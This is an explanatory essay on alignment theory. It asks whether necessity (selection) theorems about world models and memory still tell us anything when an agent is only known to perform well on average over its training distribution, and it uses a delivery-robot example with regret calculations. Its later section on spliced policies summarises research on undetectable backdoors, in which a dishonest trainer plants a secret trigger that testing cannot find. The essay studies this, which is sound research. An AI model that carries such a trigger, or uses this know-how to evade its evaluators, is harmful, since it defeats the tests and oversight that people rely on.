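# Which alignment conclusions survive if necessity theorems hold only on the training distribution

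## What do necessity theorems require of an agent, and what does training supply?

A necessity theorem, also called a selection theorem, is a proof that any system meeting a stated standard of success must have a stated property, such as a model of its surroundings, a certain kind of memory, or consistent preferences. These theorems interest researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing their inner workings, which they can read only in part. But they can measure how well a system performs, and they could use a necessity theorem to infer something about its inner workings from that performance, without inspecting them.

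Necessity theorems typically require good performance across a wide range of goals or environments, sometimes across every member of a very large class. Training gives evidence of good performance in situations like those it included. Many of the failures that worry alignment researchers would happen in other situations, such as when a system moves into a setting its developers did not foresee.

### A robot in one building

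Suppose a company trains a delivery robot in a four-storey office building. The robot receives camera images, signals from the lift and a goal such as "take this parcel to room 214". It can move, turn or call the lift. Its *policy* is the rule that maps the goal and its observations so far to its next action. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as just this rule. The definition doesn't specify how the system computes the rule, so a neural network and an enormous lookup table could have the same policy.

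*Regret* is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one. If the best policy would deliver the parcel to room 214 in 90% of attempts and the robot does so in 81%, its regret on that task is 1 − 0.81/0.90, or 0.1. A regret of 0 means no policy could do better, and a regret of 1 means complete failure. *Average regret* weights each task by how often it turns up, while *worst-case regret* is the regret on the task where the policy does worst. The two can differ greatly. If one delivery in a thousand goes to a basement archive, and the robot always fails there but is perfect everywhere else, its average regret is 0.001 and its worst-case regret is 1.

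The *training distribution* describes how likely each situation and task is to turn up in training, and its *support* is the set of inputs with nonzero probability. Trips to the archive are rare but in the support, while trips around the hospital across the street are outside it. An input is *unfamiliar*, or off-distribution, if it is very rare under the training distribution or outside its support.

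A *world model* is information in a system that is enough to predict what follows from each action. For the robot, this means the probability P(s′ | s, a) that state s′ comes next when it takes action a in state s. An example is the probability that the lift arrives within a minute of a call from the lobby. An approximate world model gets each of these probabilities right to within some margin. A system *encodes* a world model if an observer could work the model out from the system's policy or internals. It *uses* the model if it computes its actions with the model. Proving that a system encodes a world model doesn't prove that it uses one, and Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem concerns only encoding.

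### From success to structure

Classical control theory mostly shows that a system can plan and act well if it has a good model of its surroundings. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) points out that such results leave open whether a system could succeed without such a model. A necessity theorem rules that out. It typically states that every policy with regret of at most δ on every task in class T has structure M, with a precision that depends on δ.

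The theorem covers every policy that does well on the whole class T, regardless of architecture or training method. If we know only that a policy does well on a smaller class, we can't conclude anything about it from the theorem as stated. Nayebi, whose own theorems require only low average regret on a specified family of tasks, acknowledges that no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states its goals never test.

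In 2021 the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a research programme around results of this type, which he called selection theorems. Natural selection, market competition and machine-learning training all favour systems that succeed by some measure. If success requires a certain structure, these processes should tend to produce it. Wentworth wanted to learn which data structures could represent an agent's goals and world model, what inputs they take and how they fit together.

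A selection theorem may prove only that systems without a given structure do worse than some system with it. Anyone applying the theorem then has to add the premise that the selection process favours systems that do better. That premise depends on the training distribution, because training can favour a policy only for what it does on training inputs.

### The good regulator theorem

The classical necessity theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that responds to events S in a system with events R. Together, S and R determine an outcome Z. In one of their examples, a hunter fires at a pheasant. S includes the bird, the wind and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is where the shot goes. Conant and Ashby counted regulation as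 successful when it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which roughly means that the outcome varies as little as possible.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gives response r₁ to an event s and sometimes r₂, and that these lead to different outcomes. Moving a little probability from one response to the other would make the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal, which lowers the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator was not optimal. Every response an optimal regulator gives to s must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing that outcome. The regulator is then a function from events in the system to responses. Conant and Ashby call a regulator of this form a model of the system.

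Conant and Ashby's result covers only the simplest optimal regulators, and they allow that others may do equally well while being "unnecessarily complex". For this reason, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that Conant and Ashby's paper does not strictly prove what its title claims.

The more damaging flaw is in the definition of a model. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as a model of a system if its action is a function of the system's state, and a constant function qualifies. Suppose the robot's only job is to stay in its charging bay, and its brake holds no matter what bumps into it. If the robot always brakes, the outcome never changes and its entropy is zero. The robot then counts as a model of the building, although nothing in the building affects what it does. Richens and colleagues raise this objection. Wentworth (2021),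 in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof lets the regulator observe the system's state directly, so a device that merely copied the state to its output would also qualify.

Wentworth's repair gives the regulator information in two rounds and requires it to store something in between. The second round determines which "game" it must play. Suppose the games are varied enough that, whenever two first-round observations warrant different beliefs about the system, the best play differs in at least one game. Then a regulator that plays every game optimally, and stores as little as it can, must store exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states given its first-round observation. The robot, for example, looks round the building in the morning but learns only at noon where the parcel has to go, so it must store whatever any of the possible deliveries might require.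 If there were only one possible delivery, and it was undemanding, the robot could store nothing. Virgo and colleagues instead prove that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs that it updates on sensory input, but they accept that these beliefs may be trivial.

### Low regret under many shifts

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved the much stronger result that any agent with low regret under a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

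A causal model, formally a causal Bayesian network, consists of a graph whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others, without forming loops, and a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. Unlike a table of correlations, it also predicts what happens when something from outside forces a variable to take a new value.

In Richens and Everitt's setting, an agent makes one decision based on some observations, and a known utility function scores the decision against the state of the environment. They assume that the decision does not change the parts of the environment that affect the score, as when a program labels an image. They also assume that no single policy is best under all possible circumstances. This second assumption excludes cases like the robot with its brake on, so the old counterexample does not apply.

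A *shift*, in the main theorems, is a local intervention that changes a variable's value from v to f(v), where f may not depend on any other variable. Examples are locking the lift doors open, moving every charging point two metres to the left, and reversing a yes/no signal. Shifts also include mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q, and this covers adding random noise. Hiding some of the agent's inputs counts too. Shifts do not include changes to the utility function, changes to which variables exist, or biases in how the data was selected.

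The agent receives a description of the shift and has to respond without retraining. In Richens and Everitt's example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. The doctor cannot experiment on them, and has to know how the treatment acts on the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. Telling the agent about the shift makes its task easier than it usually is in practice, but this does not weaken the conclusion, because an agent that has to detect the shift itself still needs the same knowledge.

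The proof infers probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose the robot can deliver by lift or by ramp. Delivery by ramp is always worth 0.6, while delivery by lift is worth 1 if the lift is free and 0 if it is busy. An observer knows these values and wants to find p, the probability that the lift is busy when the management holds a conference.

- With a conference, the lift is worth 1 − p on average, so its advantage over the ramp is 0.4 − p.
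- If engineers hold the lift free, its advantage is 0.4.
- Under a mixture, with a conference at probability q and a free lift otherwise, the advantage is 0.4 − qp. It reaches zero at q = 0.4/p.

The observer now describes a series of mixtures to the robot, raising q each time, and notes the value at which an optimal robot switches from the lift to the ramp. If it switches at q = 0.5, then p = 0.8. A similar procedure for days when the management forbids conferences might give 0.1. The difference between the two figures is the effect of conferences on the lift, which the observer has learned from the robot's decisions alone. Richens and Everitt work through a case with two hidden yes/no variables in this way, then extend the method from the direct causes of the utility to the causes of those causes, until it covers everything that affects the utility.

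For an agent with zero regret, the method recovers the causal graph and all its probabilities exactly. With some regret, the switching point is less precise. The error in each probability grows in proportion to the regret, as long as the regret is small, and the recovered graph may omit weak causal links. Both results hold for "almost all" environments; the exceptions require exact numerical coincidences. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to find low-regret policies under such shifts.

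The set of shifts has to be large because each unknown probability can be inferred only from shifts that bear on it. If nobody ever varies the conferences, we can't infer what conferences do from the robot's choices. A robot that has only had to cope with a broken lift and a blocked corridor could manage with two stored responses. The full theorem assumes low regret under all mixtures of interventions, which can produce any probability distribution over the environment's variables. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still reveal some causal knowledge, though less than the whole network.

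Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, remove one restriction by extending the result to agents whose actions change their environment, as a robot's normally do. The extended result still applies only to agents that adapt to shifts.

### What training supplies

Training adjusts a system to reduce its average loss, a numerical measure of error, on a sample of situations. If the system also does well on new situations from the same source, its developers can infer that its average loss on the training distribution is low. They can't infer from this that its loss is low in every situation or on other distributions.

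Low average regret guarantees little about rare tasks. If average regret is ε, a task that makes up a share p of the distribution can have a regret of at most ε/p. For the basement archive, ε and p are both 0.001, so the bound is 1, the highest possible regret. For the hospital across the street, p is zero, so average regret by itself places no bound on what the robot does there.

More data from the same source does not always help. If a lamp beside the lift is usually lit when the lift is busy, the robot may learn the joint frequencies of lamp and lift exactly after a year in the building. Those frequencies fit a building where the busy lift switches on the lamp equally as well as one where people see the lamp and crowd into the lift. The two buildings behave differently only once someone removes the bulb. Richens and Everitt say of their own theorem that training across many environments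 creates an incentive to learn a causal model, but if the training data do not determine which model is true, the agent cannot learn it and will fail to generalize. The theorem describes what a robust agent must have, but does not establish that a given training run has produced one.

### New goals, changed environments, new histories

A policy takes in a history and a goal, and it operates in some environment. Each of these can be unfamiliar.

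A new *goal* means a new instruction in the same building, such as collecting a parcel from the fourth floor, having it signed for in room 120, and then returning to the bay. Richens and colleagues studied this case, usually called task generalization. They proved that an agent with low regret on a rich enough set of multi-step goals in one fixed environment encodes a model of how that environment responds to actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomize their actions and to environments they only partly observe.

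When the *environment* changes, the agent gets a familiar instruction, but the building is different. This is domain generalization, the subject of Richens and Everitt's theorem.

The remaining case is a new *history* of observations. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that receives no description of its environment and must infer what it needs from experience. For example, a robot might reach a junction that looks the same whether or not the lift is in service, although the correct turn depends on which it is. The robot can choose well only if it has kept some trace of what happened earlier. Yamin and colleagues prove that if an agent is close to optimal in both conditions, the distribution of its memory contents at the junction must differ between them. Suppose every good policy passes the junction, a wrong turn there lowers the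 result by 0.5, and the robot is within 0.05 of the best possible result in each condition. If we ignore the discounting of later rewards, the two distributions must then be at least 0.8 apart on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The theorem would not require any difference if one turn were good enough in both conditions.

A history can be new even when the environment and the task are familiar. For example, a robot may never have encountered a lift that fails, recovers and fails again within ten minutes, even if its training included lift failures, the same building and the same errand. In practice the cases overlap, because a changed environment usually produces new histories too.

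Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with the earlier one and conclude that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Their argument uses two variables at the same moment, one of which causes the other, such as the lamp and the lift. To act optimally for every goal in the existing building, the robot needs only the joint probabilities of the lamp's and lift's next states, given the present state and the robot's action. Almost any such set of probabilities is compatible with causation in either direction between lamp and lift, so the robot can be optimal without any information about the direction. But it needs that information to be robust to someone tampering with the lamp.

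The two theorems compared here have somewhat different assumptions, and Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal knowledge task generalization requires. The asymmetry still matters in practice. A long record of success at new errands in one building is evidence that the robot can handle other errands there, but it does not show that the robot would cope if the building changed.

### The conclusions at stake

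Three conclusions in alignment research depend on inferring a system's structure from its success, or on similar reasoning. The first is that a system has a particular goal, inferred from its competent pursuit of that goal wherever anyone has watched it. The second is that any sufficiently capable system contains a model of the world, which supports the hope that interpretability research, the study of trained networks' internals, will find one. The third is that capable AI systems will be coherent agents, meaning that they will act as if they maximized expected utility. It relies on coherence theorems, which prove that an agent acts this way if it avoids certain losing patterns of choice.

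## What is still proved when success is only average over familiar inputs?

Richens and colleagues assume that an agent has low regret on every goal in a very large class, but training gives evidence only of low regret on average over the goals and situations it included. Part of their conclusion still follows from this weaker assumption, and we can calculate how much.

### Low regret on every goal

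The goals in the theorem consist of steps, each of which requires some state or action now, at the next moment, or eventually. A goal with n steps in sequence has depth n, and a composite goal can be met by completing any one of several sequences. For example, the robot might have to either take the lift to the fourth floor and then deliver the parcel to room 412, or find a porter and hand it over. On every composite goal up to a given depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ limits worst-case regret.

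Like Richens and Everitt's proof, this one derives probabilities from the agent's choices, here between two branches of an either-or goal. Suppose the lift arrives promptly, meaning within a minute, in 80% of calls from the lobby, and an observer wants to learn this figure from the robot's behaviour. The observer picks a number k and tells the robot either to turn left and then have the lift arrive promptly on at most k of ten calls, or to turn right and then have it arrive promptly on more than k of ten. The first turn commits the robot to one branch, and the robot can't influence the lift, so an optimal robot turns towards the likelier branch. For k = 7, "more than 7" has a probability of 0.68, so the robot turns right. For k = 8, "at most 8" has a probability of 0.62, so it turns left.

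The switch comes at the median number of prompt arrivals. If the robot switches at k prompt arrivals out of n calls, the observer estimates the probability as (k − ½)/n. In the ten-call version, k is 8 and the estimate is 0.75. With 1,000 calls, k would be 800 and the estimate 0.7995. Regret makes the switching point less certain, because the robot may then choose the less likely branch when the two probabilities are close. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at either 8 or 9 in the ten-call version.

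If P is the true transition probability and n the number of attempts, which takes goals of depth 2n + 1, the error of the estimate is at most

√( P(1 − P) / (n(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.8 and n = 1,000, the error is 0.013 when δ = 0.1 and 0.04 when δ = 0.9. It goes to zero as n grows for any δ below 1. An agent therefore encodes an exact model even if it does only a tenth as well as possible, provided it does so on every goal of every depth.

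Rare events are an exception in practice. If the lift breaks down on one call in a thousand, the same formula with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1 allows an error of about 0.001, which is as large as the probability itself. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with some regret, or with a limit on the depth of its goals, may not need to learn such unlikely transitions, so some kinds of accident could be missing from its model even when the full theorem applies.

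An agent that deals only with immediate outcomes doesn't need a model. Richens and colleagues prove that if we know only that an agent is optimal for goals it must achieve directly after its first action, and nothing about its performance on longer goals, we can't use its policy to bound the transition probabilities. The agent needs to know only which action is best for each immediate outcome. If a lobby has two call buttons that work equally well, pressing either one is optimal, whether the lift then comes 10% of the time or 90%.

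### Agents that fail completely on some goals

If δ = 1, the error bound divides by zero, so the theorem is uninformative if the agent fails completely on even one goal. Richens and colleagues tested this case in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. They then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone, using simpler either-or goals of the form "n successes in a row, or m failures in a row".

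At every walk length and goal depth, the agents had a regret of 1 on some goals. Even so, the mean error of the recovered model fell from 0.171 for agents with the least experience and the shallowest goals to 0.031 for those with the most experience and the deepest goals. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest goal depth the agents could handle with an average regret of 0.04.

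An agent with a good model can still fail almost completely on such goals, because long runs magnify small errors. Suppose the true probability of success is 0.50 and the agent's model puts it at 0.53. If the agent must choose between aiming for 200 successes in a row and 190 failures in a row, it will choose the successes, which are far more likely under its model. In fact, the failures are about 1,000 times as likely, so its regret is 0.999.

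Whether a mean error of 0.031 is good depends on which transitions are averaged. For each state and action, the probabilities of the 20 next states add up to 1, so a model that called every transition impossible would have a mean error of just 0.05 over all of them. The same model's mean error would be at least 0.2 over the five or fewer next states that can occur. The reported errors are consistent with this narrower average, because a walk of 10,000 steps gives about 100 trials of each action in each state, and an estimate of a probability near 0.2 from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03. If the average covers only the next states that can occur, the recovered models were good.

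The agents in this experiment planned with an explicit learned model, so there was a model to recover. The experiment is evidence that the recovery method works even when an agent fails completely on some goals. It doesn't show whether an agent built in another way would need a model to achieve low average regret. The agents' long random walks also covered nearly all of the environment, so little in the tests was unfamiliar.

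### Prediction as a bet

Nayebi gives an average-case proof that holds for any architecture and does not assume that the agent is optimal or that its policy is deterministic.

The proof treats a prediction as a bet. Suppose the robot has to bet on whether the lift will arrive within a minute. If the probability of arrival is p, a bet on "yes" wins with probability p and a bet on "no" with probability 1 − p. The *margin* m = |p − ½| measures how far the event is from a coin flip. If w is the probability that the robot makes the less likely bet, its regret is

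δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

For p = 0.8, the margin is 0.3 and the fraction is 0.75. An agent that always bets "no" wins 20% of the time when it could have won 80%, so its regret is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75. If it bets "no" a tenth of the time, its regret is 0.075. When the margin is zero, both bets are equally good, so we can't infer from regret how the agent chooses.

Now pick a number γ and call a test *confident* if its margin is at least γ. The fraction in the formula increases with the margin, so a wrong bet on a confident test costs at least

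c(γ) = 4γ / (1 + 2γ).

If the average regret over all the tests in an evaluation is δ̄, then wrong bets on confident tests make up at most δ̄/c(γ) of all bets.

For γ = 0.25, a test is confident if the probability of "yes" is at least 0.75 or at most 0.25, and c is 0.667. With an average regret of 0.02, wrong bets on confident tests make up at most 0.02/0.667 = 3% of all bets. If half the tests are confident, the agent gets at most 6% of those wrong, but if only 3% are confident, the agent could get all of them wrong.

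An agent can make few wrong bets without being able to tell situations apart. If the lift almost always came promptly, a device that always bet "yes" would have very low regret, like the robot with its brake on. Nayebi rules this out by requiring the evaluation to include a minimum share of confident tests where the right bet is "yes" and a minimum share where it is "no".

### From bets to transition probabilities

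To recover a model of a fully observed environment, Nayebi returns to the either-or goals with "at most k" and "more than k" successes in n attempts. An agent that randomizes may have no sharp switching point. But adding up its probabilities of choosing "more than k", for every k from 0 to n, gives a figure that plays the same role. The regret condition is an average taken evenly over all transitions and all values of k. The mean error of the estimated transition probabilities is then at most

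t/√n + δ̄/c(γ), where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)),

plus small terms of order 1/n. The term t/√n comes from values of k near the median, where the branches are about equally likely and regret hardly constrains the choice. It shrinks as n grows. The term δ̄/c(γ) comes from wrong choices elsewhere, and n does not affect it.

With γ = 0.25, an average regret of 0.02 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.017 + 0.030, or about 0.047. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. A mean error of 0.047 by itself allows about 94 of these to be wholly wrong, meaning that the model gives a probability of 0 to a transition that always happens, or 1 to one that never does. A model that assigns every transition a probability of 0 has a total error of 100, so the guarantee is hardly better than no knowledge. Nayebi also gives a sharper bound that uses the fact that most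 of the probabilities are small. It lowers the limit on mean error to about 0.038, equivalent to 75 wholly wrong transitions.

Better proofs could not remove all of this error. Suppose that in four of the 20 states every action has a certain outcome. An agent chooses optimally on all the either-or goals, except that in these four states it bets as if each action led somewhere else. The four states have 20 combinations of state and action, and for each one the agent is wrong about both the transition that happens and the one it bets on. This makes 40 of the 2,000 transitions wrong, and the average regret is just under 0.02. The agent meets Nayebi's condition, but its choices encode a false model of a fifth of its environment.

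The uniform condition bounds regret on every goal, so even a worst-case regret of 0.9 rules out complete failure on any of them. This is why the condition forces the model to become exact as the goals get deeper. An average regret of 0.02, by contrast, allows complete failure on 2% of the goals at any depth.

The recovered probabilities describe what happens after an action. If the agent's actions count as interventions from outside, this is causal knowledge about their effects, but it does not include what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a robot can press either of two buttons to call a lift. In one building, chance decides whether the lift comes, whichever button the robot presses. In another, chance decides each time which button will work. Either button works half the time in both buildings. If the robot presses the left button and it fails, the right one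 would also have failed in the first building but would have worked in the second. Nayebi uses a case of this form to prove that an agent could be optimal on every either-or goal without encoding this difference.

### What an agent must remember

When an agent sees only part of the state, Nayebi replaces transitions with tests on future observations. A test pairs a series of actions with a possible result, such as whether the lift will come if the robot waits two minutes and then calls it. Bets at even odds are no longer enough to recover the probabilities. Nayebi constructs environments where the best bet on every test is the same, even though an event might have a probability of 0.6 in one and 0.9 in another, for example.

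Adding bets at other odds solves the problem. The agent chooses between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and the chance at which it switches reveals the probability. The ramp served the same purpose in the delivery example for Richens and Everitt's theorem. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the mean squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). For an average regret of 0.02 and ten lotteries, this is 0.0425, so a typical error could be about 0.2. An agent could also be exactly right on 96% of the tests and, on the other 4%, treat events that are sure to happen as impossible.

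Nayebi's memory theorem concerns pairs of histories that end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, as at the junction that looks the same whether or not the lift is in service. Suppose the lift will come with a probability of at least 0.75 after one history and at most 0.25 after the other. If both histories leave the robot's memory in the same state, it will bet the same way after each. Its probabilities of betting wrongly then add up to 1, and its average regret over the pair is at least c(γ)/2, or one third. If the regret averaged over all pairs and tests is 0.02, the cases in which the robot confuses two such histories have a total probability of at most 2 × 0.02/0.667 = 0.06.

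This 0.06 is a probability over combinations of a pair of histories and a test. If every test separates every pair, the agent can confuse at most 6% of the pairs, but if only a tenth of the tests separate any given pair, it could confuse 60%.

A similar calculation applies if the tests fall into blocks, such as tests about lifts and tests about doors. The limit for each block is 0.06 divided by the block's share of all tests. For a block with a 20% share, the limit is 0.3. For a block with a 5% share, the result is 1.2, which is above 1 and so sets no limit.

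A robot may therefore fail to remember rare conditions. Suppose the lift was out of service in 1% of the histories that ended at the junction. About 2% of randomly drawn pairs of these histories will combine a working lift with a broken one. A robot that never remembers the state of the lift confuses the two histories in every such pair, but its average regret can still be 0.01 or less, so the theorem does not rule it out.

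Nayebi also proves that, under further conditions, two agents must have equivalent memories. Both agents' regret must approach zero on the same evaluation. Neither may keep any distinction that the confident tests don't require, and the evaluation must include tests for every distinction that they do require. An observer could then work out either agent's memory state from the other's. This equivalence holds only on the support of the evaluation distribution. Two robots trained in the same office could store equivalent information there but unrelated information in a hospital.

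### Conditions that remain uniform

Cifuentes's extension to randomizing agents and partial observation keeps the uniform condition that the agent's regret be at most δ on every goal in the class, from every starting state, with δ below ½. At δ = ½, an agent could settle each either-or goal with a coin toss and reveal nothing. For agents that don't randomize, Cifuentes shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough. This makes the class much smaller, but the agent still has to do well on every goal in it.

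The result applies even to a robot with no working sensors. The goals refer to the true state of the building and have no time limit, so after choosing which way to turn at the start, the robot can wander at random until it happens to have called the lift often enough. It needs to know about the lift only to make that first choice. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to the agent's observations instead, an optimal agent would not have to know the underlying world.

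Yamin and colleagues use both kinds of condition in their theorem about memory. Their agent must come close to the best possible result for every goal in every domain. A domain is a version of the environment, such as one with the lift out of service. This requirement is uniform, so a robot that always failed when the lift was broken would not qualify, however rarely the lift was broken in training. But the result within each domain is an average over everything that might happen there, so the agent may do badly after unlikely sequences of events. Good policies also need to reach the critical junction only with some minimum probability.

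Yamin and colleagues tested the idea in a small maze with a fork, where the controls for up and down were swapped in one of two domains. Agents without memory reached the right end in 19% of trials, and agents with memory in 75–88%. When the agents with memory came back to the fork after trying one arm, a simple classifier identified the domain from their internal state with 97–100% accuracy. On their first arrival, before they had any evidence about the controls, the classifier did no better than chance.

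Another theorem by Yamin and colleagues shows how to decode a model of the local effects of actions from an agent's memory. The theorem assumes that the memory is good enough to predict the value of certain test goals after every history that can occur, which success in training can't establish.

### From training to use

The average results hold for whatever distribution the tests come from. To apply them to a system in use, we have to compare that distribution with the training distribution. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in training and Q(x) its probability in use. An input here includes the environment, the goal and the history so far. Suppose no input is more than B times as likely in use as in training, so that Q(x) ≤ B × P(x) for every x. If δ(x) is the regret on input x, then

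average regret in use = Σ Q(x) δ(x) ≤ B × Σ P(x) δ(x) = B × average regret in training.

If the average regret in training is 0.02 and B is 10, the average regret in use is at most 0.2. If B is 50, the limit is 1, which every policy satisfies.

The actual regret can reach the limit if all the failures are on inputs that become more common. For example, the robot might fail only on deliveries to the basement archive. If the office is reorganized and the share of those deliveries rises from one in a thousand to one in twenty, B is 50 and the robot's average regret rises from 0.001 to 0.05.

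The limits on wrong bets and on confused histories grow in the same proportion, but they start higher, so they become uninformative sooner. The table below gives the limits for an average training regret of 0.02 and γ = 0.25.

| B | Average regret in use | Wrong bets on confident tests | Confused histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
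| 20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | no limit |
| 50 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The guarantee about transition probabilities becomes uninformative even earlier. In the 20-state environment, B = 2 raises the sharper bound on the mean error to 0.068, while assigning every transition a probability of zero gives a mean error of only 0.05.

We need the same rule to connect Nayebi's theorems with training. The theorem about transitions averages evenly over every transition and every value of k, which is unlikely to match the training distribution. If either-or goals about the archive were a hundred times rarer in training than in an even spread, B would be at least 100. Probably no one will ever tell an office robot to call the lift 10,000 times and have it arrive promptly at most 8,000 times. Goals like this are outside the support of its training, so low regret on ordinary deliveries does not satisfy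 the theorem's condition. Developers could set such goals in a simulator and measure the regret directly, but the evidence would then come from these tests, not from the robot's record of deliveries.

Many small changes can also make B large. Suppose 20 independent features of a situation are each 1.2 times as common in use as in training. A situation with all 20 features is then 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times as likely in use as in training. If the robot's regret depends on only a few of the features, the developers need to compare only how often those occur, but they would have to know which ones they are.

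If an input that occurs in use has zero probability in training, no finite B satisfies the condition. We can still bound the average regret by treating such inputs separately. If they make up a share s of the inputs in use, and all the others satisfy the condition for some B, the average regret in use is at most s + B × δ̄, where δ̄ is the average regret in training. This bound assumes complete failure, a regret of 1, on every input that has zero probability in training. With s = 0.05, B = 10 and δ̄ = 0.02, it is 0.25. If the company moves its robot to the hospital across the street, s is 1, and the bound no longer guarantees anything because regret can't exceed 1 anyway.

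## Is behaviour on unfamiliar inputs really unconstrained?

If we know only that a robot has low average regret in an office, the theorems and the training record are consistent with any behaviour in a hospital. But training probably could not produce every such behaviour.

### The splicing argument

A *spliced policy* copies one policy on familiar inputs and a different one on all others. An example is a robot that acts just like the trained one in the office but drives in circles in any other building. The splicing argument has three premises:

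1. The theorem's condition concerns only how well a policy does on familiar inputs.
2. A spliced policy meets this condition if the policy it copies on familiar inputs does.
3. A spliced policy can do anything on all other inputs.

It follows that we can't use the theorem to infer anything about what a policy does on unfamiliar inputs.

The splice meets the condition, but this needs a short proof because a robot's actions affect what it sees next. A history counts as familiar if the trained robot has some chance of reaching it in training. Both robots start from the same histories and choose actions with the same probabilities, so they are equally likely to reach each next history, and any history they reach is familiar too. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The spliced robot therefore never reaches a point in training where it would act differently, so it has the same regret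 as the trained robot on every training task.

A splice can also change what the robot does on rare training tasks, such as trips to the basement archive, because these tasks barely affect its average regret.

A theorem of this kind cannot prove that every qualifying policy has a given property on unfamiliar inputs if some policy lacks that property there. Suppose one proved that every qualifying policy keeps to the right in hospital corridors, which are unfamiliar inputs. We could take any qualifying policy and replace its behaviour in hospitals with that of a policy that keeps to the left. The new policy would still qualify, so the theorem would be false.

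The argument does not apply if the theorem's condition also covers the unfamiliar inputs. For example, a splice that failed completely on one of the goals in Richens and colleagues' theorem would not meet that theorem's condition. The argument may also fail if the theorem covers only a restricted class of policies. Suppose a robot can predict the lift's waiting time only as a straight-line function of the hour. Its predictions for 9 and 10 o'clock then fix its prediction for midnight, so a splice that changed only the midnight prediction would fall outside the class. Nayebi's proof does not restrict the class of policies in this way, so every splice stays within it.

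### What the stronger claim assumes about training

A theorem covers every policy that meets its condition, while a training run returns just one of them. To conclude that nothing constrains this policy on unfamiliar inputs, we would also have to assume that training has no *inductive bias*, which is a tendency to favour some of the policies that fit the data over others.

Splicing works on familiar inputs too. Suppose the robot trains on a record of 10,000 deliveries. A policy that copies the correct actions on those deliveries and acts at random on every other one fits the record perfectly. If training picked at random among all the policies that fit, the robot would do no better than chance on its next delivery in the same building. Trained networks usually do far better than chance on new examples from the source of their training data, so training methods clearly have inductive biases.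 It remains uncertain how far the same biases shape behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and what they favour there.

### Triggers that no efficient test can find

Some spliced policies are practical to build. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could deliver a classifier that passes all the bank's tests but approves any application with a slight alteration that only the company knows how to make.

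Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of procedures. One trains the classifier and produces a secret key. The other uses the key to turn any input into a very similar one that the classifier labels differently. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting classifier from an honestly trained one. The altered inputs must therefore be vanishingly rare in the training distribution.

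The weaker version of the result concerns algorithms that can query the classifier but can't look inside it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that these algorithms can't detect. A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ.

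In the stronger version, the algorithm also receives a complete description of the classifier and its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this version for two simple types of model, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The dishonest trainer runs the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses.

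We therefore can't rely on testing to rule out a spliced policy, and in some cases full access to the model doesn't help either. But the proof concerns a trainer who deliberately plants a trigger, so it gives no reason to think that an honest trainer would produce one by accident.

### Equally good networks that diverge

Researchers can learn which behaviour honest training leaves undetermined by repeating the training with a different *seed*, the number that determines random choices such as a network's initial weights and the order of the examples. If two networks differ only in their seeds but behave differently on new inputs, the data and the training method did not determine that behaviour.

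In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the initial weights of the final, classifying layer. On new examples from the training source, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs of sentences that share their words but not their meaning. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". When the subject and object were swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

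Guessing would have scored about 50%, so a network that scored 0% was following a consistent rule. It treated a second sentence as implied by the first if it used the same words, a shortcut that usually works on the training data. The seeds affected how much each network relied on this shortcut. On five of the six main categories in the unfamiliar test, the 100 networks had fairly similar scores.

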